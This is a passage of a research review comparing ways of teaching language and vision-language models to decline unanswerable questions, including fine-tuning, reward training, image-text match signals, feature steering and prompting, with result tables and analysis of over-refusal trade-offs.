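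The abstract reports that Rep2Act's average F1 is 1.1 points higher than GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o has the higher accuracy (66.7% against 64.9%), and the smaller GPT-4o mini has a slightly higher F1. Both GPT-4o models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The gains also vary suspiciously across subsets. Rep2Act improves most on tables, where blank cells reveal the label. Training on hidden and illegible details may have taught the model to decline when part of a picture is blank. All three scores fell on general images, the subset closest to VAD-R's photographs, though the untuned model already did fairly well there when prompted.

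UNK-VQA's official protocol gives weaker results. The model's accuracy at judging whether questions were answerable rose from 52.44% to 54.78%. On a multiple-choice version with three candidate answers and an "unanswerable" option, its accuracy rose from 18.68% to 28.22%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Shortcuts or narrow coverage

A model that does well on one dataset and badly on the next may have learned a shortcut. For example, a model that has learned to respond to inpainted patches will do badly on unedited photographs. VAD-R shows little sign of shortcuts in the question or the image alone, because probes given only one of them predicted its labels no better than chance. Rep2Act could still have learned a cue that requires both, such as the size of the object the question asks about, or a cue from the added training examples, where every refusal comes from VizWiz.

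Miyai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on questions with incompatible answer options, which a model can detect from the text alone, halved its dual accuracy on random images. Either reliance on this text shortcut or narrow training coverage could explain the drop, since the training set contained no random images.

Separating the two would require two training sets with the same types of unanswerable question, one with a shortcut and one without, and a test on a third dataset. Chandu and colleagues ran an inpainting check that came close to this, but they published no numbers from it.

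Narrow training coverage is a better-supported explanation for poor transfer. Miyai and colleagues trained only on questions with deleted options or only on questions with random images. Neither training set helped with the other type of question, even though a model can't solve either type from the text alone.

The mismatch between VAD-R and UNK-VQA follows the same pattern. VAD-R's unanswerable questions are mostly about details that are too small, blurred or hidden, while more than three quarters of UNK-VQA's are unanswerable for other reasons, such as needing outside knowledge. Rep2Act's training data contained hardly any questions of this second kind.

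Broader training data seems to transfer better. CertainlyUncertain includes knowledge questions and ambiguous ones, and adding it to ordinary instruction data raised accuracy on UNK-VQA by 13 to 22 points, although more frequent refusals could account for part of that. KoNA, which covers five reasons for declining, raised accuracy on MM-UPD by about 20 points, compared with more than 60 on its own single-part queries. These studies used different models and metrics, and CertainlyUncertain is far larger than VAD-R, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of broader coverage. They do show that not every curated dataset transfers as weakly as VAD-R.

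### Where the stronger doubts come from

The broadest claims against fine-tuning for abstention come from text-only experiments. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalizes poorly across domains and models, and that fine-tuning can even weaken it. It cites *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) for the first claim and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) for the second, but neither experiment quite matches the summary.

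Feng and colleagues used essentially the same procedure as the later versions of R-tuning, replacing a model's wrong answers with refusals. This was one of eleven baselines for their own methods, in which several language models check each other's answers.

Fine-tuning models to abstain often worked well on questions like those in training. ChatGPT tuned on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 75.1% of questions, the best result of any method Feng and colleagues tried with that model and dataset. But on Knowledge Crosswords, puzzles that require combining several facts, tuning produced a model that declined every question. The researchers attribute this to the training set, where most targets were refusals because the puzzles were so hard.

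By the earlier calculation with the SFT loss, a model that can't tell the two groups apart learns to refuse at the rate $s$ at which refusals occur in training. But its behaviour also depends on how it turns probabilities into text. Feng and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two options to the tenth power. If the opening is a single choice between refusing and answering, the chance of a refusal becomes

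$$\frac{s^{10}}{s^{10}+(1-s)^{10}}.$$

At $s=0.6$ this is about 98%. A model trained on a dataset with 60% refusals can therefore refuse nearly everything, even though it has learned the 60% rate exactly.

The claim about generalization comes from an appendix experiment. Feng and colleagues tuned on one dataset and tested on another, and also tuned one model on training data built for a different model. They report that abstention decisions became less accurate in both cases.

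We should expect the failure across models, because the labels record what one particular model got wrong. The failure across datasets is more worrying, but some of it could come from the share of refusals in the training data. A model tuned on hard puzzles learns to refuse often and will then refuse too many easy questions, even if it can tell which questions are harder. These experiments concern gaps in a model's knowledge, so they don't test whether a VLM trained to notice a hidden object in one dataset will notice one in another.

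### Rewriting a small part of the training data

Luo and colleagues' own experiments support curated data more than their summary of earlier work does. They asked which examples in an ordinary SFT dataset affect abstention, and what happens if a developer changes those examples. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them only on text.

To find the relevant examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to refusals on 300 unanswerable questions. The influence of a training example $z$ is

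$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $L$ is the SFT loss on that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. A positive value predicts that giving $z$ more weight will make refusals more likely. One such example asks for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and its target response declines. A negative value predicts the opposite. One example at that end asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and its target goes on to compare them.

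Luo and colleagues took the top or bottom 2.5% of the training data in this ranking and retrained each model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. To rewrite an example, they kept the question and replaced the response with one of many differently worded refusals. They also tried replacing responses with ones that encourage answering.

Deleting or doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. There was reason not to expect too much from this, because the formula's prediction holds for a tiny change in weight, and deleting an example isn't a tiny change. Rewriting examples worked much better, probably because it changes an example's content and not just its weight. The table compares rewriting the examples with the most negative influence to rewriting the same number of random examples.

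| Model (text-only tests) | Recall: original | Recall: random rewritten | Recall: selected rewritten | Precision: original | Precision: selected rewritten | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: selected rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 66.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 74.6% | 63.8% | 69.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
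| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 77.0% | 67.7% | 70.1% | 70.0% |

Using a ranking to choose one response in forty to rewrite as a refusal raised abstention recall by 7 to 16 points, while rewriting randomly chosen responses raised it by 0 to 5. Gemma3-4B had the weakest result in this table, but its recall rose by 21 points when the rewritten examples came from the other end of the ranking. The choice of questions to refuse clearly matters, which is the basic premise of a curated dataset.

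The last two columns make this result less impressive. Accuracy, which here appears to be the share of correct choices between answering and abstaining, hardly moved. Judging from the figures, OLMo2-7B went from declining roughly 11% of answerable questions to about 24%, which cancelled out the gain on unanswerable ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge some over-refusal and point to higher F1 scores. The rewriting may partly cause the over-refusal, since it attaches a refusal to every selected question, including any that have a good answer.

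The gains in recall were also largest on questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and these two kinds make up most of the 300 questions used to find influential examples. The gains were much smaller on subjective questions and on questions whose context lacks a needed detail. Luo and colleagues present this as a strength, because the model isn't simply refusing more often everywhere. But for a developer who wants abstention in general, it is the clearest text-only evidence that training on refusals mostly teaches a model to abstain on the types of question those refusals cover.

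### When later training rewards answering

The claim that fine-tuning can erode abstention comes from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions from 20 text-only datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test models from 2024 and early 2025. They treat a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only in part, so many mixed responses would count as abstentions. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

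To find out how each stage of training affects abstention, they used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after every stage. The developers started with Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text, and applied SFT, then DPO on preference data, and finally reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks whose answers a program can check.

Abstention recall tended to rise during SFT and DPO on most kinds of question. The exception was underspecified context, where a passage leaves out something the question needs. The paper's introduction gives the example of asking how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on the dog's weight, which isn't given. Recall on these questions dropped sharply during SFT. The final stage of reinforcement learning then lowered recall from its level after DPO.

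The claim that fine-tuning erodes abstention is therefore accurate for one kind of question but misleading for most others. The SFT data was also general instruction data, so the drop shows what can happen when training lacks refusals, not that curated refusals fail. Kirichenko and colleagues tentatively suggest the same cause, a lack of underspecified prompts in the training data, and propose adding more, but they didn't test that remedy. The drop may also be exaggerated, because a starting model that merely continues text sometimes fails to answer without detecting that anything is missing.

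Underspecified context is the most relevant of these categories for VLMs. A photograph that doesn't show where a woman is going is much like a passage that doesn't give the dog's weight. If the pattern carries over to images, ordinary instruction tuning would damage the kind of abstention that visual datasets try to teach.

Training for reasoning seems to harm abstention further. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% worse on average. It was also worse on mathematics and science questions, the subjects the reasoning models had trained on. When one of these models, s1.1, was allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it reasoned at greater length and its accuracy rose. Its abstention recall, however, stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems with missing information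 and fell on another. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers during training pushes models towards definite responses. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem in how leaderboards score models.

Those models had not first learned abstention from a curated dataset, so their losses are only indirect evidence about models that had. Two VLM studies described earlier give more direct evidence, but their results differ. Song and colleagues found that DPO after SFT cut the share of unknown questions that LLaVA-1.5 refused from 82% to 14%. The KoNA models could still decline the right part of a query after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

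The results probably differ because the later stages rewarded different behavior. KoNA's reinforcement learning still rewarded declining, while the preference pairs in the other study apparently pushed the model back towards answering. Abstention can therefore survive more training if that training continues to encourage it. However, both later stages were designed with abstention in mind. A harder and more realistic test would take a VLM that has learned to abstain, train it on ordinary image questions or on reasoning problems that all have answers, and then measure its refusals again.

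## Reward training, steering and prompting compared with fine-tuning

Abstention learned by SFT may carry over poorly because the curated data is too narrow, or because SFT makes poor use of it. He and Chen's Rep2Act, which adds losses on the abstention decision, beat plain SFT by 10 points on familiar questions, so the training method matters. Other researchers have trained models with rewards, given them an extra input signal or left their weights unchanged. An experiment can show that one of these methods uses curated data better than SFT only if both use the same base model and data, and few experiments meet this condition.

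### Separate rewards for describing and judging

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained VLMs on images that leave it unclear whether helping would be safe. For example, a user shows a photograph of unlabelled capsules, which could be vitamins or illegal drugs, and asks how to store them long term. The model should abstain because evidence is missing, but that evidence concerns safety, so the task is close to safety refusal.

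The method has four steps:

1. Other models write 3,000 example traces, each with a description of the image, a judgment of whether the evidence suffices, and a response. Half of the traces are correct, a quarter have a false description, and a quarter have an accurate description followed by an unjustified judgment.
2. A small VLM, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, learns to predict whether each part of a trace is correct. It becomes the reward model.
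3. SFT on 1,000 of these traces teaches the main model, Qwen 3.5 2B, to write in the three-part format.
4. The main model then trains by reinforcement learning on 2,500 other image-prompt pairs, and the reward model scores each part of its responses.

The last step uses GRPO, the algorithm that also trained the KoNA models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses (four here), and each receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

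$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at each step. If one of four responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The model learns from its own responses, so nobody has to write a target response.

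If all four responses give confident storage advice, an outcome-only reward is zero for each, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With separate scores, a response that at least described the capsules as unlabelled can still earn a higher reward than the others. To measure this benefit, Reddy and colleagues trained a second reward model on the same traces but with a label only for the final response.

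The resulting models were tested on 931 ambiguous image-prompt pairs. A response counted as correct only if it declined because of the ambiguity, so a confident refusal counted as wrong. The clear images came from a separate test with 1,200 questions.

| Training | Qwen 3.5 2B: ambiguous | Qwen 3.5 2B: clear | Gemma 4 E4B: ambiguous | Gemma 4 E4B: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66% | 47.42% | 58.97% | 60.08% |
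| SFT, then outcome reward | 48.34% | 54.67% | 55.42% | 62.58% |
| SFT, then separate rewards | 61.55% | 54.08% | 63.59% | 63.17% |

Separate rewards improved abstention by 13 points for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, without hurting performance on clear images. But the paper reports no model trained with only the SFT stage, so the experiment compares two rewards and can't show that reward training beats SFT. Reddy and colleagues say the SFT stage teaches only the format, but half of the 3,000 traces concern ambiguous images, so a random 1,000 would include about 500 of them and may well have taught some abstention too.

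The size of the gain also depends on the judging rules. When the same judge model, GPT-5.4, used a different rubric to check for over-abstention, abstention on the ambiguous images was 21.8% for the untuned Qwen model, 72.5% with the outcome reward and 91.1% with separate rewards. The untuned model's rate under the first rubric was 48.66%, so the judge must have scored more than a quarter of its responses differently under the two rubrics. Separate rewards did better than the outcome reward under both rubrics and for both models, which is the more dependable result.

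Over-abstention on clear, safe images rose from 0.3% to 4.8% with separate rewards and to 11.7% with the outcome reward. If all errors count equally, training with separate rewards improves on the untuned Qwen model once ambiguous images make up about 26% of the total, based on the gain measured with the first rubric, or about 6%, based on the gain measured with the second.

Some of the improvement may come from models learning to decline whenever a picture looks artificial. All of the ambiguous training images are AI-generated, while the clear ones come from existing benchmarks. The ambiguous test images are also AI-generated, by the early image generator Stable Diffusion, so a model using this shortcut would do well on them. Reddy and colleagues rotated among three generators to hide the style of any single one, but this doesn't hide the difference between generated images and photographs.

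### Reward training and SFT on the same questions

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), a text-only study, comes closer to the missing comparison. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples, in which the target response to an unanswerable question was a refusal followed by a statement of what information was missing. They then trained the model with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

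Every response in the required format earns one point. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns another point, a wrong answer earns nothing more, and "I don't know" loses a point. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if a verifier model accepts the explanation of what is missing.

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let $p$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, $a$ the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, $c$ the chance of an accepted explanation if it isn't, and $\lambda$ the penalty for a needless refusal. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

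$$p>\frac{a+\lambda}{a+\lambda+0.3+0.7c}.$$

With $a=0.6$ and $c=0.8$, the threshold is 41% without a penalty and 65% with the penalty of 1. A developer can therefore set the balance directly, which isn't possible with the SFT loss. The reward still favours a wild guess over "I don't know" on a hard but answerable problem. Kalai and colleagues criticize the same incentive in leaderboards.

| Training (text-only) | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right reason |
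|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| SFT alone | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO without SFT | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| SFT on both sets of questions | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |

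The full method raises the refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 59 points, and SFT alone accounts for 42 of them. SFT also teaches the model to explain why a question is unanswerable. GRPO without SFT produced many refusals but few correct explanations, probably because the verifier was too strict for an untrained model to earn the extra 0.7 reward for a correct explanation. In a sample of 174 explanations of mathematics problems, the verifier rejected 94 that a stronger model accepted.

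The last row is the closest to a fair comparison of SFT and GRPO. Liang and colleagues extended SFT to the GRPO questions, using responses written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained for as many iterations as GRPO. Extended SFT refused 10 points more of the unanswerable questions than GRPO, but correctly answered 10 points fewer of the answerable ones. GRPO therefore gives more correct outcomes when fewer than about half of the questions are unanswerable, as is the case in most uses.

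Some of that advantage may come from the written targets used in SFT. Extending SFT lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, while refusals of answerable questions rose by only 6.8 points, so at least part of the loss came from worse answers. Copying a larger model's reasoning could be the cause. Without its penalty for needless refusals, GRPO over-abstained far more than extended SFT did, so much of the benefit seems to come from that penalty rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

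Both methods needed curated data. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, the model refused only 4.4% of unanswerable test questions, although it answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly. The test questions come mostly from the same collections as the SFT data. On two unfamiliar test sets, the full method raised refusals of unanswerable questions by 9 to 10 points, but the paper gives no SFT-only results for those sets, so it is still unclear whether rewards transfer better than SFT.

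### Adding an image-text match signal

*CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) gives the VLM extra information about whether the question fits the image. This information comes from a variant of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. If the railway photograph shows a red train and the options are blue, green and yellow, each option should match the picture poorly. A small trained layer turns the match information into one additional input for the VLM, whose own weights stay fixed. A second version also trains LoRA weights that depend on the match information.

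Vardi and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on LLaVA-1.5-7B using the same 1,398 examples. The table gives dual accuracy on MM-UPD's three question types and, in the last column, accuracy on the ordinary questions. In the "extra option" row, the untuned model's prompt also offers a choice such as "None of the above", picked to suit each question type. A real user's question wouldn't include such an option.

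| Method (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Correct option deleted | Options from another question | Random image | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.6% | 12.7% | 0.3% | 66.3% |
| Untuned, extra option | 40.9% | 51.6% | 21.9% | 66.0% |
| SFT, Miyai and colleagues' 10,000 examples | 43.8% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| SFT, CLIP-UP's examples | 40.5% | 55.7% | 44.7% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-UP, constant signal | 43.1% | 49.5% | 43.3% | 56.8% |
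| CLIP-UP, VLM fixed | 47.8% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 59.7% |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA | 49.3% | 56.6% | 53.4% | 60.7% |

On the same data, CLIP-UP with LoRA beat SFT by about 9 points on deleted options and random images, but by only 1 point on incompatible options, which a model can spot from the text. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 3 points lower than SFT's.

The constant signal is a useful control because it contains no information about the image. Averaged over the three types, it still produced 87% of the fixed-VLM version's gain. Most of the improvement must therefore come from an added input that makes LLaVA more willing to decline, while the match signal itself adds about 6 points. This fits the findings that some VLMs already detect missing evidence but don't act on it.

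Narrow training data also limits CLIP-UP. When Vardi and colleagues trained the fixed-VLM version only on random images, its dual accuracy on deleted options was 9.3%, compared with 47.8% after training on all three types. Miyai and colleagues had found the same weakness with SFT, so changing the training method doesn't remove it.

On five other VLMs, CLIP-UP with LoRA beat SFT by 0.5 to 8.6 points in average dual accuracy. The training data also differed, since SFT used the 10,000 examples from Miyai and colleagues, which include no incompatible options.

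The tests with open-ended questions do use the same data for both methods. Vardi and colleagues trained six VLMs on about 650 pairs from TDIUC, each with an answerable question and an "absurd" one about the same image. On new TDIUC questions, SFT reached a dual accuracy of 74% to 90%. On another benchmark, RGQA, SFT reached only 24% to 37% on questions made unanswerable by replacing words. This was still 4 to 18 points better than prompting for all six models, so the fine-tuning partly transferred. CLIP-UP with LoRA beat SFT on four of the six models and did slightly worse on the other two.

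Transfer was much weaker on TUBench's questions about general images. SFT left dual accuracy below 3% for five of the six models. The fixed-VLM version of CLIP-UP raised Ovis2-16B's dual accuracy to 38.4% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by only 4 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B made a similar gain but lost 30 points on answerable questions. Adding LoRA reduced Ovis2's dual accuracy to 5.2%, which suggests that changing the weights can sometimes make abstention more specific to the training questions.

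### Steering internal features

In Dr. No, Hasanov and colleagues leave out training altogether. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of a large set (32,768 here). They look for features that are more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly declines than when it correctly answers, and the reverse. While the model reads the prompt, they change its hidden state $h$ to

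$$h'=h+g\,\alpha\,(v_A-v_C),$$

where $v_A$ sums the directions of three features linked to abstaining, $v_C$ does the same for three linked to answering, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, so answerable questions should receive a smaller push. The whole intervention adds about 1% to the running time.

The table compares it with an instruction to decline and with a threshold on the model's answer probability. The last three columns give dual accuracy.

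| Method (LLaVA-1.6 7B) | UNK-VQA: answerable correct | UNK-VQA: unanswerable declined | Correct option deleted | Options from another question | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Instruction | 6.1% | 93.8% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Probability threshold | 31.1% | 44.8% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
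| Dr. No and instruction | 4.0% | 95.8% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

Dr. No did best on random images and offered the best balance on UNK-VQA, where the instruction made the model decline almost everything. The paper's text claims an improvement over the instruction on all three MM-UPD types, but the instruction did better on two of them. The probability threshold also beat Dr. No on average across the three types, 48.1% to 44.4%.

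Much of Dr. No's effect on UNK-VQA may be a general push towards refusing. The unchanged model had a harmonic mean of 35.2% for the two UNK-VQA columns, and Dr. No raised this to 38.7%. Adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option raised it to 38.0% at the best setting. The choice of features matters, since random ones gave 35.6%.

Hasanov and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model or CLIP-UP, although they used CLIP-UP's data to choose Dr. No's settings for MM-UPD. They also chose a different layer and strength for each benchmark, so the results don't show how well a single layer and strength would work on a mixture of questions.

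### What prompts can do for stronger models

The models in these experiments have at most 16 billion parameters, and larger models respond better to instructions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested three 2025 models on MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions about university-level problems and long documents. About half the questions are unanswerable because the researchers removed, damaged or contradicted the evidence, or rewrote the question.

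With a standard prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B declined between 1% and 17% of the unanswerable questions. A stronger instruction that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised this to between 18% and 71%. The researchers also tried a multi-agent setup in which a second model call checks the answer and can replace it with "I don't know". No configuration exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which they take as a sign that better prompts and more agents aren't enough.

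That threshold makes the results look worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest on the documents, where it answered 64.6% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 71.2% of the unanswerable ones when given the stronger instruction. Even with the standard prompt, it answered only 67.3% of the answerable questions correctly, so the questions were too hard for it to score much above 65%. The stronger instruction lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and raised abstention by 54 points. This is worthwhile once about 5% of questions are unanswerable, whereas most of the fine-tuned VLMs have a higher break-even share on their own test sets. With the same instruction, the multi-agent setup was less selective, raising the model's abstention to 94.3% but cutting correct answers to 45.4%.

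Instructions were less effective at getting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decline some kinds of unanswerable questions than others. Even with the stronger instruction and step-by-step reasoning, it declined only 26.2% of the university-level questions whose image had a crucial part masked or cropped out, compared with 78.5% when the question no longer made sense. On the documents, it declined 86.4% of questions whose evidence was missing but only 37.6% when the evidence contradicted itself.

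Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that effective abstention requires training designed for it. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the cases where instructions fail, but they tested no model trained to abstain, so their experiments can't show that training would do better.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table lists what each experiment holds fixed. When SFT and another method use the same examples, the other method usually scores a few points higher, with some exceptions. Training on only one type of example in CLIP-UP and removing unanswerable questions in Abstain-R1 both had larger effects. On this limited evidence, data coverage matters more than the choice between SFT and these alternatives.

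| Study | Comparison | Same base model | Same training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Separate rewards against outcome reward | Yes | Yes | Separate rewards better; no SFT-only model |
| Liang and colleagues (text-only) | SFT then GRPO against SFT alone | Yes | No, GRPO adds questions | GRPO abstains more and answers slightly better, with more needless refusals |
| Liang and colleagues (text-only) | SFT then GRPO against extended SFT | Yes | Same question sources, but SFT copies written responses | GRPO answers better; SFT abstains more |
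| Vardi and colleagues | CLIP-UP against SFT, LLaVA-1.5-7B, multiple choice | Yes | Yes | CLIP-UP better by 4 to 6 points in dual accuracy |
| Vardi and colleagues | CLIP-UP with LoRA against SFT, five other VLMs, multiple choice | Yes | No | CLIP-UP better by 0.5 to 8.6 points |
| Vardi and colleagues | CLIP-UP with LoRA against SFT, six VLMs, open questions with replaced words | Yes | Yes | CLIP-UP better on four, slightly worse on two |
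| Hasanov and colleagues | Dr. No against instructions and thresholds | Yes | No SFT model tested | Depends on the type of question |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Instructions and multi-agent checks | Yes | No trained model tested | More abstention, at a small to large cost in accuracy |
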